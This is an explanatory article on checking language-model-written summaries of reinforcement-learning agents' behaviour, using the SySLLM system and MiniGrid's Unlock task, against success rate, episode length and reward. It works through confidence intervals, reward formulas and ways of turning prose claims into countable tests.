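# Checking written explanations of agent behaviour against success rate, episode length and reward

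## Agents, episodes and written explanations of behaviour

A written explanation of agent behaviour describes how a trained computer program, or agent, goes about its task. Most agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its situation and acts until the task ends, collecting a numerical reward as it goes. Training makes it more likely to act in ways that earn more reward. The result is usually a neural network, and because nobody can read a neural network's strategy from its weights, people use written explanations instead. Large language models can now write these from logs of what the agent did, but they write fluently whether or not the explanation is right. One common check is to compare the explanation with how often the agent succeeds, how long it takes and how much reward it collects.

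### A key, a door and seventy steps

Unlock is a task from MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds that researchers use as test beds. The world is a grid of square tiles with walls, a key and a locked door. The agent has six actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up, drop, and toggle, which opens the door if the agent holds the key. Nothing moves except the agent. It succeeds if it opens the door within 70 steps and fails otherwise. It sees only a window of tiles around its position, perhaps seven by seven.

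An episode is one run, from the start until the door opens or the agent takes its seventieth step. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards from that run. The agent picks each action using its policy, a function $\pi$ that takes an observation and returns a probability for each action, so two episodes with the same starting layout can go differently. In Unlock, the agent receives a reward when the door opens. The reward is close to 1 for a quick success and shrinks with the number of steps taken, and a failure earns nothing.

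The three outcome metrics are averages over many episodes. Success rate is the share of episodes in which the door opened. Episode length is the mean number of steps, and total reward, also called return, is the mean of what the agent collected per episode. Suppose an agent opens the door in 12, 18 and 20 steps, then runs out of time after 70 steps in a fourth episode. Its success rate is 0.75 and its mean episode length is 30, although no episode lasted close to 30 steps.

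In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on Unlock and measured it over 500 episodes. It had a success rate of 0.93, a mean episode length of 20.25 steps and a mean reward of 0.73. An agent that chose its actions at random never opened the door, so all its episodes ran to 70 steps.

### Explaining one decision or a whole policy

Explaining why an agent turned left at a particular moment requires different methods from explaining how it usually finds the key. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the literature up to 2024 by what each method explains, and counted 90 works on single actions, 176 on whole policies and only 13 on particular sequences of actions. A success rate is an average over episodes, so it can be evidence about how the agent generally behaves, but it isn't defined for a single action such as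 a left turn.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains single decisions. The system first trains a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) to imitate the agent. To explain a decision, it follows the tree from the root to the leaf that gives the agent's action, then has a language model put the tests along that path into words. It needs only a record of states and actions, not access to the agent's network.

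Explanations of agents did not start out as prose. One older approach shows people selected video clips. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, picks the clips by asking how much is at stake in each state $s$:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the reward to come if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual. The score is high when the worst action would lead to much less reward than the best. The film includes only high-scoring moments, each with a few steps before and after for context. A variant also discards near-duplicates.

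Saliency maps explain single decisions by agents that take images as input. They lay a heat map over the image to mark the pixels that supposedly influenced the choice most, though whether they did has to be tested by experiment. A third family of methods extracts rules by fitting a decision tree or a list of if-then statements that mimics the network. These rules can be precise, but a tree small enough to read may not mimic the network well.

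Viewers of clips have to work out the pattern in an agent's behaviour themselves, while a written explanation describes it for them. Earlier text systems filled in fixed templates, and *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) criticises one well-known template method as too rigid. It also cites research suggesting that people prefer text to graphics whatever their expertise, and that text can lead them to rely on AI too much, which is a problem if the text is wrong.

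### How SySLLM writes a policy summary

SySLLM (Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models) produces a policy summary, a short description of how an agent behaves across many episodes. It is a good system to examine because its developers published both the procedure and the numbers needed to check its output. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) presented a first version in March 2025, and the 2026 conference paper extended it.

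The process starts by running the trained agent, for 50 episodes in the MiniGrid tasks. A language model cannot do much with a raw grid of numbers, so two functions called captioners describe each step in words. The observation captioner produces something like "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", and the action captioner produces "turn left" or "pick up". For MiniGrid, both follow hand-written rules. The language model can only guess at whatever the captions leave out, which limits every later step.

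The captions go into a log, the textual experience buffer. According to Admoni and colleagues' first version, each entry has five fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Episode number | Which run the step belongs to |
| Step number | Position of the step within the run |
| Captioned observation | What the agent saw, in words |
| Captioned action | What it did, in words |
| Cumulative reward | Total reward in the episode so far |

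The last row matters because the language model gets the reward along with the behaviour and can work out episode lengths from the step numbers. When a finished summary states how many steps the agent needs, the model may have copied the figure from its input. A match with the measured episode length is then evidence that the model read its input correctly, but very weak evidence about how the agent finds keys.

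(There is a small puzzle here. In the published pseudocode, the program writes each entry before the environment returns that step's reward, and it stops writing when the episode ends. Taken literally, a reward that arrives only on the final step would never enter the log. But the prompt explains that a blank next action marks a successful ending, which suggests that the real log has one more row than the pseudocode.)

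The prompt for Unlock contains the goal, the six actions and the 70-step limit. Its instructions are to describe recurring patterns, navigation strategies and differences between episodes, and to estimate how far the agent can see. The model is also explicitly instructed to include quantitative metrics, such as the number of steps and success rates, to avoid trivial statements and to write for non-technical readers. The log comes after the prompt, so the model receives the agent's goal before the record of what the agent did.

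Some logs, such as those from the Minecraft-style survival game Crafter, are too long for the language model to process at once. SySLLM splits these logs into separate pieces that each fit, summarises each piece, and then summarises the summaries, repeating the process if the result is still too long. After the first round, the model's input is its own earlier summaries rather than the log, so a mistake in one of them can carry into later summaries uncorrected.

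Finally, the system has to settle on one text, because a language model gives a somewhat different answer each time. The first version generated ten candidates. A second model, an embedding model, converts each candidate $T_i$ into a list of numbers $\phi(T_i)$, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With $K$ candidates, the average of these lists is the centroid, and each candidate has a distance from it:

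$$c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi(T_i), \qquad d_i = \lVert \phi(T_i) - c \rVert$$

SySLLM ranks the candidates by distance from the centroid and takes the middle one, or the fifth closest of ten. The reasoning is that texts near the centroid tend to be general and texts far from it tend to dwell on particulars, so the middle is a compromise. This seems a sensible way to avoid an eccentric summary, but it does not test whether the summary is true, because the candidates are compared only with one another and never with the log. If all ten contain the same false statement, the chosen one will contain it too.

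### Why the prose needs checking

Admoni and colleagues warn that naive use of language models risks producing fluent, plausible descriptions that do not match the policy. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows one way this happens. They simulated a search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the intention behind every move. Under the "rescue" policy, agents dealt with rubble and victims as they came across them. Under the "search" policy, they explored every room first.

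Some moves fit both the rescue policy and the search policy. For example, an engineer heading east might be going to rubble or to an unexplored room. For such moves, the researchers gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a raw sequence of states and actions, and asked for an explanation. The explanations named the right strategy 60% of the time when the agents were following the rescue policy, but in none of 20 cases when they were following the search policy. The explanations were based on the assumption that agents on a rescue mission behave like rescuers. Giving GPT-4 the chain of tests from the decision tree raised the figure for the search policy to 90%, although only 35% of those explanations identified the agent's specific goal.

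This matters for SySLLM, whose prompt also states the goal in advance. Twenty samples is few, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer models still make mistakes on simpler questions. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, asked three open-weight models questions with exactly computable answers, such as which action is best in a given state or whether the goal is still reachable. The strongest model passed 85% of the cases, the next 70%, and the smallest 43%, which is worse than the 51% scored by random answers. The questions concern the environment and the best way to act in it. A model that gets them wrong has a poor basis for describing any agent, though one that gets them right could still misdescribe a particular agent.

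Readers can't be relied on to catch the errors either. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 participants to mark false information in explanations, and found no significant relation between what they marked and what was false. With so few participants, that result doesn't prove much by itself. The interviews provide stronger evidence. Some people recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it just as much or more, because they thought it could be true of some other agent.

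The sample summary that Admoni and colleagues printed with their first version has a slip that anyone could miss. It opens by describing the agent's behaviour across 70 episodes. The log held 50. (Seventy is the step limit, which may be where the number came from.)

An explanation can be checked against outcome metrics by working out what success rate, episode length or reward it implies and comparing that with measurements over many episodes. This would catch a summary that praised the random agent's efficiency, but it can miss errors about how an agent perceives or acts. The same sample summary puts successful episodes at about 15 to 25 steps, which fits the measured mean of 20.25. It also includes the inference that the agent has "a limited perception range" and must move closer to distant objects to detect them. That inference is doubtful because the researchers gave this agent a wide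 view to contrast it with a short-sighted one, and the accurate step count does not support it. Agents with different strategies can also have the same success rate. An agent that heads straight for the nearest key and one that follows the right-hand wall until it finds a key could both open the door in 93% of episodes.

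## What success rate, episode length and reward can show

A success rate of 0.93 estimates the probability that the agent opens the door from a freshly generated starting position, and a second batch of 500 episodes might well give 0.92 or 0.94. Mean episode length and mean reward are estimates too. In most MiniGrid tasks, the success rate and mean length determine the mean reward, so a summary that agrees with all three has passed fewer than three independent tests.

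### How precise the estimates are

Let $S$, $L$ and $R$ be the success rate, mean length and mean reward over $n$ episodes. Each has a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual episodes divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average gives a 95% interval, meaning that about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value. For the goal-directed Unlock agent's success rate:

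$$SE(S) = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{500}} \approx 0.011$$

The interval therefore runs from about 0.91 to 0.95. With 50 episodes the standard error rises to 0.036, and the interval runs from 0.86 to slightly above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The formula assumes that errors in the estimate follow a bell curve, and they don't when there are only three or four failures. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate near 0 and 1, gives about 0.82 to 0.97.

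SySLLM's log contains 50 episodes, while the published metrics come from 500. An agent with a true success rate of 0.93 could easily succeed in 44 or 49 of the 50 logged episodes. A summary that reported 0.88 or 0.98 could then accurately reflect its log and still disagree with the published table.

The formula gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score, so it can't be used there. If an agent succeeds 500 times out of 500, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, since an agent that fails that often has about a one-in-twenty chance of 500 straight successes. At that rate, an agent that has to avoid lava would fall in about once every 170 attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

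The published reward for the goal-directed agent is 0.73 ± 0.21, where 0.21 is the standard deviation, not a margin of error. The standard error is $0.21/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.009, so the interval for mean reward is roughly 0.71 to 0.75.

(The random agent's reward is 0.00 ± 0.01, which is odd. Five hundred failures would all earn exactly zero, with no spread at all. Unless the 0.01 is a slip, the agent must have opened the door at least once, and its success rate of 0.00 is a rounded figure. A single success at step 68 or 69 would fit every number in the row.)

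### Three trained networks are not 500 independent trials

These intervals assume that every episode is an independent draw from the same agent. But Admoni and colleagues say their MiniGrid figures cover 500 episodes and three seeds. A seed is the number used to start a program's random number generator, and training with a different seed produces a different network, even if everything else stays the same.

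Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare reinforcement learning experiments to experiments on rats. An agent is like one rat, and the algorithm that produces agents is like the subspecies. Agents produced by the same algorithm differ because they start with different random weights and have different experiences while learning. When the researchers trained 30 agents on one small maze with the same algorithm, the best and the worst performed very differently.

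Episodes from the same network share that network's quirks. If $k$ networks play $n$ episodes between them, in equal shares, the uncertainty about the training method's average success rate $p$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the success rate across networks. Running more episodes shrinks only the right-hand term, so shrinking the left-hand term takes more training runs.

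Suppose the three networks open the door in 0.99, 0.96 and 0.84 of episodes. The average is 0.93, although no network has that success rate. The 95% interval for the training method runs from about 0.73 to the maximum of 1. It uses a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96 because three values give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the networks had scored 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92, the interval would be about 0.91 to 0.95, much the same as the interval from the pooled episodes. The pooled figure of 0.93 could come from either set of networks.

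The right interval depends on what the summary describes. A policy summary usually describes one trained network and is best compared with that network's own success rate, for which the simple interval is fine. But if the log came from one network and the table averages three, a true summary could differ from the published figure by far more than the simple interval allows. Researchers could help by publishing the three success rates separately.

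### Working out the reward from the other two metrics

The Farama Foundation's *Unlock* page in the official MiniGrid documentation defines the reward as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for a success and 0 for a failure. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still uses this rule, in mazes with and without a locked door.

Every failure in Unlock lasts exactly as long as the step limit, $M$. Failures therefore contribute $(1-S)M$ steps to the mean length, and the remaining $L-(1-S)M$ steps come from successes. Each success earns 1, minus 0.9/$M$ for every step. Averaging over all episodes gives:

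$$R = S - 0.9\,\frac{L-(1-S)M}{M} = 0.9\left(1-\frac{L}{M}\right) + 0.1\,S$$

The form on the right shows that mean reward is mostly mean length rescaled. If the success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.77 while mean length stayed the same, mean reward would drop by only 0.016.

The table below compares this formula with the figures Admoni and colleagues published for their seven MiniGrid agents. The comparison uses a limit of 70 steps for every task, which is Unlock's limit but a guess for the other tasks.

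| Agent | Success rate | Mean length | Reported reward | Reward from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.93 | 20.25 | 0.73 | 0.733 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.77 | 44.43 | 0.41 | 0.406 |
| Unlock, random | 0.00 | 70.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 1.00 | 17.20 | 0.78 | 0.779 |
| Crossing | 0.94 | 24.80 | 0.67 | 0.675 |
| Lava Gap | 1.00 | 10.82 | 0.90 | 0.861 |
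| Red-Blue Doors | 0.88 | 17.06 | 0.70 | 0.769 |

The formula reproduces the reward of all three Unlock agents and the Dynamic Obstacles agent. It also reproduces the Crossing agent's reward, allowing for rounding in the success rate. For these five agents, the reward adds no information because a reader could calculate it from the success rate and episode length.

The three metrics sometimes provide even less independent evidence. An agent that never succeeds always reaches the time limit and earns no reward, so all three metrics for the random agent show only that it never succeeds. If an agent always succeeds, its reward can be calculated from its mean episode length alone.

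Something similar happens in Crafter, a survival game, where the researchers reported the number of achievements an agent unlocks instead of a success rate. The resource-collecting agent averaged 11.33 achievements and a reward of 10.43, while the random agent averaged 2.29 achievements and a reward of 1.39. In both cases, the reward is 0.90 lower than the achievement count. Crafter adds 1 to the reward for each new achievement, subtracts 0.1 for each health point lost and adds 0.1 for each one regained. An agent starts with nine health points, so if it dies it has lost 0.9 overall, and its reward is its achievement count minus 0.9.

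Other software uses different reward rules for the same or similar tasks, so a reader has to know the rule to interpret a reward. *β-DQN* (2025) gives a reward of the step limit divided by 100 for opening the door in Unlock and subtracts 0.01 for every other step. With a limit of 70, mean reward would be $0.7S - 0.01(L-S)$, and the goal-directed, short-sighted and random agents would score about 0.46, 0.10 and −0.70 with their behaviour unchanged. The MiniGrid wrapper in the software library MushroomRL replaces any positive reward with 1, according to the library's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.minigrid_env*, so mean reward equals success rate. The Farama Foundation's *WallGap* task, in a 3D relative of MiniGrid, deducts at most 0.2 for slowness instead of 0.9, so its reward depends mostly on success. Under all these rules, reward is still a function of success and steps.

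When the return is a nonlinear function of episode length, the average return depends on the spread of episode lengths as well as their mean. In the maze that Patterson and colleagues used, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, but the return shrinks by 1% for each step before the last, so an episode of $T$ steps has a return of $0.99^{T-1}$. An agent that always takes 51 steps averages 0.61. One that takes 1 step half the time and 101 steps the other half has the same mean length but averages 0.68.

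### Where the formula does not fit

In Lava Gap, the agent has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava to reach a goal. The reported reward is higher than the formula gives. The success rate is 1.00, so failures can't explain the difference. The likely explanation is a different step limit. According to *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), larger MiniGrid environments have higher limits, and the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap* page lists three map sizes. With no failures, the formula simplifies to $R = 1 - 0.9L/M$. Solving for the limit, $M$, gives about 97 steps, or 93 to 102 allowing for rounding, so a limit of 100 would fit.

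In Red-Blue Doors, by contrast, the reported reward of 0.70 is lower than the calculated 0.77. The agent has to open a red door and then a blue one. Opening the blue door first ends the episode at once, according to the Farama Foundation's *Red Blue Door* page. Such a failure might last ten steps instead of 70. It lowers the mean length without earning any reward, so a formula that assumes long failures overestimates the reward.

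If the limit was 70 steps, successful episodes must have contributed 14.0 steps to the mean length of 17.06, because that is the contribution at which the time penalty makes the mean reward 0.70 when the success rate is 0.88. The other 3.06 steps came from the 12% of episodes that failed, which works out at about 25 steps per failure (20 to 31, allowing for rounding). That fits an agent that sometimes opens the wrong door and sometimes runs out of time. But the averages would also fit a limit of about 53 steps, with every failure running to the end. The individual episode lengths would show which explanation is right.

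In this environment, reward adds information because failures can end at different times. If the time limit is known, the average length of a failure can be calculated from the success rate, mean episode length and mean reward. A summary that described the agent as occasionally choosing the blue door first would imply that some failures were short. The numbers could count against that summary if every failure lasted until the time limit.

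### Averages that mix successes and failures

The goal-directed Unlock agent's mean episode length of 20.25 steps includes both successes and failures. Seven per cent of episodes failed after 70 steps, which adds 4.9 steps to the mean. Successes account for the other 15.35, so the average success took $15.35/0.93$, or about 16.5 steps. The same calculation gives 36.8 steps per success for the short-sighted agent, whose overall mean is 44.43.

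SySLLM's sample summary estimated 15 to 25 steps for successful episodes, so the average to compare it with is 16.5, not 20.25. Both averages are within that range, but 16.5 is close to the bottom. If the estimate had been 18 to 25 steps, the summary would have looked right against 20.25 but wrong against 16.5.

Failed episodes are so long that they make up 24% of the goal-directed agent's steps, though only 7% of its episodes. SySLLM logs every step, so if the 50 logged episodes resemble the 500 measured ones, failed episodes supply nearly a quarter of the language model's input for the goal-directed agent and more than a third for the short-sighted agent.

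The mean length from a small sample depends heavily on how many failures the sample happens to contain. One extra failure among 50 episodes raises the mean by just over one step. A sample of 50 would contain three or four failures on average, but there is nearly a 3% chance that it would contain none. The agent would then appear to succeed every time, taking 16 or 17 steps on average.

Rewards are skewed in the same way. Successful episodes had an average reward of about 0.79 ($0.73/0.93$), and every failed episode had a reward of 0. If every success had the same reward, a mix of 93% successes and 7% failures would have a standard deviation of 0.20, close to the reported 0.21. Nearly all the spread therefore comes from whether the agent succeeded rather than how quickly. This also means that the 0.21 measures variation between episodes, so the table doesn't show how much the three networks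 differed.

### What the time limit changes

An agent that fails at 70 steps may have been slow or stuck. For the goal-directed agent, the reported spread in reward implies that the lengths of successful episodes have a standard deviation of about five steps, and seven at most. Successful episodes average 16.5 steps, so an episode still running at step 70 is far outside the usual range. Unless a few layouts are much harder than the rest, the agent seems to have got stuck in these failures.

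The short-sighted agent's successes average 36.8 steps with a standard deviation of about 14, so some of its failures are probably episodes that the step limit cut off before the agent could succeed. A limit of 140 might raise its success rate noticeably. It could also raise the mean episode length, because any episode in which the agent was truly stuck would count as 140 steps. The same policy could therefore appear more successful but less efficient.

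The step limit affects reward even when the agent always finishes in time. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives an example from DoorKey, a MiniGrid task with a limit of 640 steps. A direct route of 18 steps earns 0.9747, and a roundabout route of 28 steps earns 0.9606. With a limit of 70, the same routes would earn 0.77 and 0.64. A summary that calls the rewards close to the maximum would be right about both routes under the 640-step limit, but hard to defend for either under the 70-step limit.

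### The choice of average

Median and mean episode length are both reasonable measures of efficiency, but they can rank two agents differently. For example, one agent might take 16 steps in 90% of episodes and time out at 70 in the rest, while another always takes 20 steps. The first has the lower median (16 against 20) but the higher mean (21.4 against 20).

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, argue that an average return should come with a measure of spread. They imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the others. Another robot cooks a decent breakfast every day. The two can have the same mean return, though most people would rather live with the second. The researchers propose a score that subtracts a penalty for inconsistency:

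$$LCB(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the policy's typical performance, $\sigma_\pi$ is its spread, and the user chooses $\alpha$ according to how much consistency matters. The recommended measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, because a few extreme episodes hardly affect it. It is the median of the distances between each episode's return and the median return.

The median absolute deviation is a strange choice for their own breakfast example. If the superb breakfasts are all equally good, at least half of the mornings are exactly at the median, so the median absolute deviation is zero however bad the burnt eggs are. The interquartile range, their alternative, is also zero because the bad mornings all fall below the lowest quartile. Unlock has the same problem, since failures are only 7% of the goal-directed agent's episodes. The ordinary standard deviation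 is affected by these failures. Better still, an evaluator can report the success rate next to the mean length of successful episodes, which separates successes from failures.

Another decision is whether to give each episode or each step equal weight. Patterson and colleagues average over steps when they measure how well an agent performs while learning, so longer episodes count for more. The goal-directed agent succeeds in 93% of episodes, but those episodes contain only 76% of its steps.

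More data doesn't resolve disagreements of this kind. Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026), in *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, studied simulations used to search for good public policies, such as rules for when to impose restrictions during an epidemic. They reproduced the structure of a published system that scores candidate rules one way during the search and another way when it picks the winner. The two methods chose different winners in 64.2% of 500 runs (95% interval 59.9% to 68.3%). Each run repeated the whole search from scratch, so the simple interval calculation for independent trials is appropriate. In a related experiment, the difference between the averages had about four times as much influence as random noise, so running more episodes would barely have helped. Where two averages ranked the candidates almost identically, the disagreement disappeared.

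The goal-directed agent is faster than the short-sighted agent whether one averages over all episodes (20.25 steps against 44.43) or only successful ones (16.5 against 36.8). A summary can therefore call it faster without specifying the average, but a summary that gives a number of steps needs to say which average it uses.

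## Turning a sentence into a claim that data can contradict

Most sentences in a policy summary don't contain a number. SySLLM's summaries include phrases such as "consistently avoids lava" and "follows a right-wall method", and a table of success rates has no column that measures either behaviour. To check such a phrase, someone first has to decide what observation would show it to be false.

### Splitting a summary into single claims

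SySLLM's summary of the goal-directed Unlock agent includes the statement that it completes episodes "efficiently, averaging 15–25 steps with near-maximal cumulative rewards". A reader could accept the step count, doubt that the rewards are near the maximum and not know whether the agent is efficient. The statement therefore contains three atomic claims, meaning claims that a reader can judge separately.

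Graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. Admoni and colleagues split these and SySLLM's summaries into key points by hand, then scored each comparison 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. The experts' scores were identical only 70% of the time, so people can disagree even about short, separate claims.

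SySLLM's key points scored 0.84 on average, but this score measures agreement with people who had watched a video, not with counts from the log. All the experts rejected one key point about the agent in the Crossing task, that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". It's hard to see what evidence could have supported this claim, because the agent receives every tile in its window with each observation and so doesn't check tiles as a separate action.

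Software can also do the splitting. *Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks summaries of large collections of text, such as restaurant reviews. A language model first breaks each sentence into claims. A second prompt replaces pronouns and other vague references, using the original summary as context. Without that step, a fragment such as "which remains consistent across episodes" would have no subject.

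### Which claims the outcome metrics can test

| Type of claim | Example | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "averaging 15–25 steps" | Outcome metrics |
| Frequency | "frequently toggles doors multiple times" | Counts of actions in the trajectories |
| Condition | Turns when it meets an obstacle | Counts of actions with and without an obstacle |
| Comparison | More cautious than another agent | The same measurement on both agents, in the same layouts |
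| Goal or cause | "sacrifices exploration efficiency for achievement unlocking" | Trajectories for the behaviour, an experiment for the reason |

Outcome metrics can test claims about outcomes, including comparisons such as "faster than". They can also test a claim about behaviour if the rules of the task make success depend on that behaviour. In Red-Blue Doors, the agent can succeed only by opening the red door first, so its success rate of 0.88 means it did so in at least 88% of episodes. Unlock has no rule about how to look for a key, so checking a claim about the agent's search requires the trajectories.

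Trajectories can test only part of a claim about goals. The last example in the table comes from the summary of the resource-collecting agent in Crafter. A log can show how much of the map the agent visited and how many achievements it unlocked. But the word "sacrifices" implies that the agent would have explored more if achievements had mattered less, and testing that requires changing something, such as the reward during training.

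Lee and colleagues sort claims by their logical form instead. Some claims are about at least one record, some about all records, and others about a number, a proportion or a ranking. The form determines how much data is needed to refute a claim. One fall into lava refutes "never touches lava", but refuting "sometimes touches lava" requires checking every episode. One form can also be nested inside another. "Consistent across episodes" presumably means that the agent behaves in a certain way most of the time in every episode. An agent that turned towards the key on 95% of all occasions could still fail this test if its lapses were concentrated in a few episodes.

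### From a phrase to a count

To make a claim testable, a checker has to specify which events count, what to measure, what to compare it with, the threshold and what result would refute the claim. For example, SySLLM's summary of the random Unlock agent includes the claim that the agent "frequently toggles doors multiple times". The events could be visits to the locked door, where a visit starts when the agent faces the door from the next tile and ends when it turns away. The measurement could be the share of visits with at least two toggles.

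A reader can calculate the answer for this agent without a log. The agent chooses each of its six actions equally often. If it has no key, a toggle does nothing, either turn ends the visit, and the other three actions also leave it facing the door. It is twice as likely to turn away as to toggle, so the chance that it toggles before turning away is 1/3. The chance of at least two toggles is 1/9, or about 11%.

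Whether 11% counts as "frequently" depends on the threshold. The claim passes at 10%, the minimum Lee and colleagues used for "common", but fails at 25%. Counting episodes instead of visits would give a higher figure, because an episode can include several visits. A checker should write down the definition before looking at the data, because someone who chose the threshold and the unit after seeing the result could get either answer.

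Claims about conditions also need a comparison group. According to SySLLM's summary, the Lava Gap agent turns or moves in the opposite direction when it encounters an obstacle. (MiniGrid has no action for moving backwards, so moving in the opposite direction starts with a turn anyway.) An agent that spun on the spot all day would fit that description. A better measurement is the difference between how often the agent turns when something blocks its way and how often it turns when the way is clear:

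$$\Delta = P(\text{turn} \mid \text{blocked}) - P(\text{turn} \mid \text{clear})$$

The random agent turns a third of the time in both situations, so its difference is zero.

Data can't contradict some claims because the task offers the agent no alternative. SySLLM's summary describes the goal-directed agent as turning towards "the nearest key or door", but Unlock has only one key and one door, so the agent never has a more distant one to choose.

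### "Near-maximal", "efficient" and "consistently"

In Unlock, the reward is 0.81 for an episode of 15 steps and 0.68 for one of 25. If the goal-directed agent takes 15 to 25 steps and its rewards are "near-maximal", then "near-maximal" has to include 0.68. A threshold of 0.9 would require the agent to open the door within seven steps, which is probably impossible in many layouts.

A fairer standard is the shortest possible solution for each layout, which a search algorithm can find exactly in a world this small. "Efficient" could then mean that successful episodes take at most 25% more steps than necessary on average. The 25% is arbitrary, but readers can see it and try a different figure.

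"Consistently" needs a unit, such as steps or episodes, as well as a percentage. Suppose an agent avoids lava on 99% of the steps it takes beside it, and takes ten such steps per episode. It would still fall in during almost 10% of episodes. Most people would call the agent consistent based on the first figure, but might not based on the second.

### Does the short-sighted agent follow the right-hand wall?

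The short-sighted Unlock agent sees only a three-by-three window of tiles. According to SySLLM's summary, the agent "follows a right-wall method, moving forward until encountering an obstacle before ...". This description can be read in two ways that predict opposite behaviour.

The right-hand rule for mazes is to walk with one's right hand on the wall. The walker turns right at any opening on the right, goes straight if there is none, and turns left only when the way ahead is also blocked. Unlock's room is closed and has no inner walls, so a right-wall follower never finds an opening and turns left at every corner. It also turns left when it first reaches a wall, because that puts the wall on its right.

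A participant in SySLLM's user study described the strategy as always turning right when the agent hits a wall, which would put the wall on the agent's left. A checker has to choose one reading before counting, and the maze rule is better because it is the established meaning.

A step is blocked if the tile directly ahead is a wall. Keys and doors don't count as obstacles, since any competent agent stops at them. For each blocked step, the checker records the direction of the agent's next turn. The phrase "moving forward until encountering an obstacle" also implies that the agent rarely turns when the way ahead is clear, so the checker records those turns too.

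| Agent | Left turns after a blocked step | Turns with a clear way ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the right-hand wall | Nearly all | Few, mostly to reach the key or door |
| Turns right at every wall | Almost none | Few, mostly to reach the key or door |
| Walks straight, then turns at random | About half | Few |
| Chooses every action at random | About half | Many |

An agent that circled the room until time ran out could supply dozens of nearly identical turns, so it's safer to count only the turn at the first blocked step in each episode. If all 50 logged episodes have a blocked step, an agent that turns at random would make 25 left turns on average, and between 18 and 32 in about 97% of samples. An agent that follows the right wall would make close to 50. A reasonable rule, set before counting, is that fewer than 40 left turns refutes the claim.

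Following a wall also means staying beside it, so the checker can measure how often the agent has a wall on its right when it moves forward. The rate expected by chance depends on the size of the room. If an agent were equally likely to be on any tile and to face in any direction, it would have a wall on its right in a quarter of its forward moves in a four-by-four room, but in only a tenth in a ten-by-ten room. A measured rate of 25% would therefore be some evidence of wall-following only in the larger room.

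The agent's success rate of 0.77 can't show whether it follows the right wall or the left. If every layout were mirrored and the agent's left and right turns were swapped, a right-wall follower would become a left-wall follower that opens the door in the same episodes, after the same number of steps and for the same reward. So if mirrored layouts are as common as the originals, the two agents have identical outcome metrics. Admoni and colleagues logged the turns that would distinguish them but did not publish a count.

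### Software that turns claims into database queries

Checking a claim against a log is a lot like checking a news article against a spreadsheet, and database researchers have tried to automate that. Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, treat a numerical claim as a query $q$ on a database $D$, together with a stated answer $e$. The claim is correct if there is an acceptable way of rounding, $p$, for which

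$$p(q(D)) = e$$

Their program, AggChecker, highlights suspicious numbers much as a spell checker highlights misspelled words. The researchers tested it on 392 claims from 53 published texts, including newspaper articles and survey reports, and found that 12% were wrong.

Working out which query the writer had in mind is the difficult part. In 30% of cases the text did not state the operation, such as a count or a sum, and 29% of claims shared a sentence with another claim. The data sets allowed an average of 38 billion possible queries. AggChecker ranked the right query first for 58.4% of claims and among its top five for 68.4%. Without human help, it caught 71% of the false claims, but only 36% of the claims it flagged were false.

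AggChecker tries many queries and favours those whose answer matches the number in the text, on the assumption that most published claims are true. This raised the share of claims for which it ranked the right query first from 10.7% to 53.1%. But the share of false claims it caught fell from 93.8% to 70.8%, presumably because some wrong query often produces the false number. Favouring queries that match the claim is the same mistake as choosing a definition of "frequently" after seeing the result.

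Later systems use language models to write the queries. *Thucy* (2025) describes a team of language-model agents that explore a set of databases and return the query behind each verdict, so an analyst can rerun or change it. *ClaimDB* (2026) is a benchmark whose claims may be supported, contradicted or impossible to settle from the data. Some concern things the database doesn't record. Claims about an agent's purpose have the same problem, because SySLLM's log doesn't record reasons.

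Evergreen can also check claims that depend on what a text means, such as the claim that most reviews are positive. A language model labels each review, and ordinary code counts the labels. In a test with 32 claims, half of them false, every query Evergreen wrote was equivalent to the one the researchers wrote by hand. With the strongest model, it caught all 16 false claims and wrongly rejected two true ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. (F1 combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were justified.) The same model scored 0.81 when it read as much of the data as would fit and judged the claims directly.

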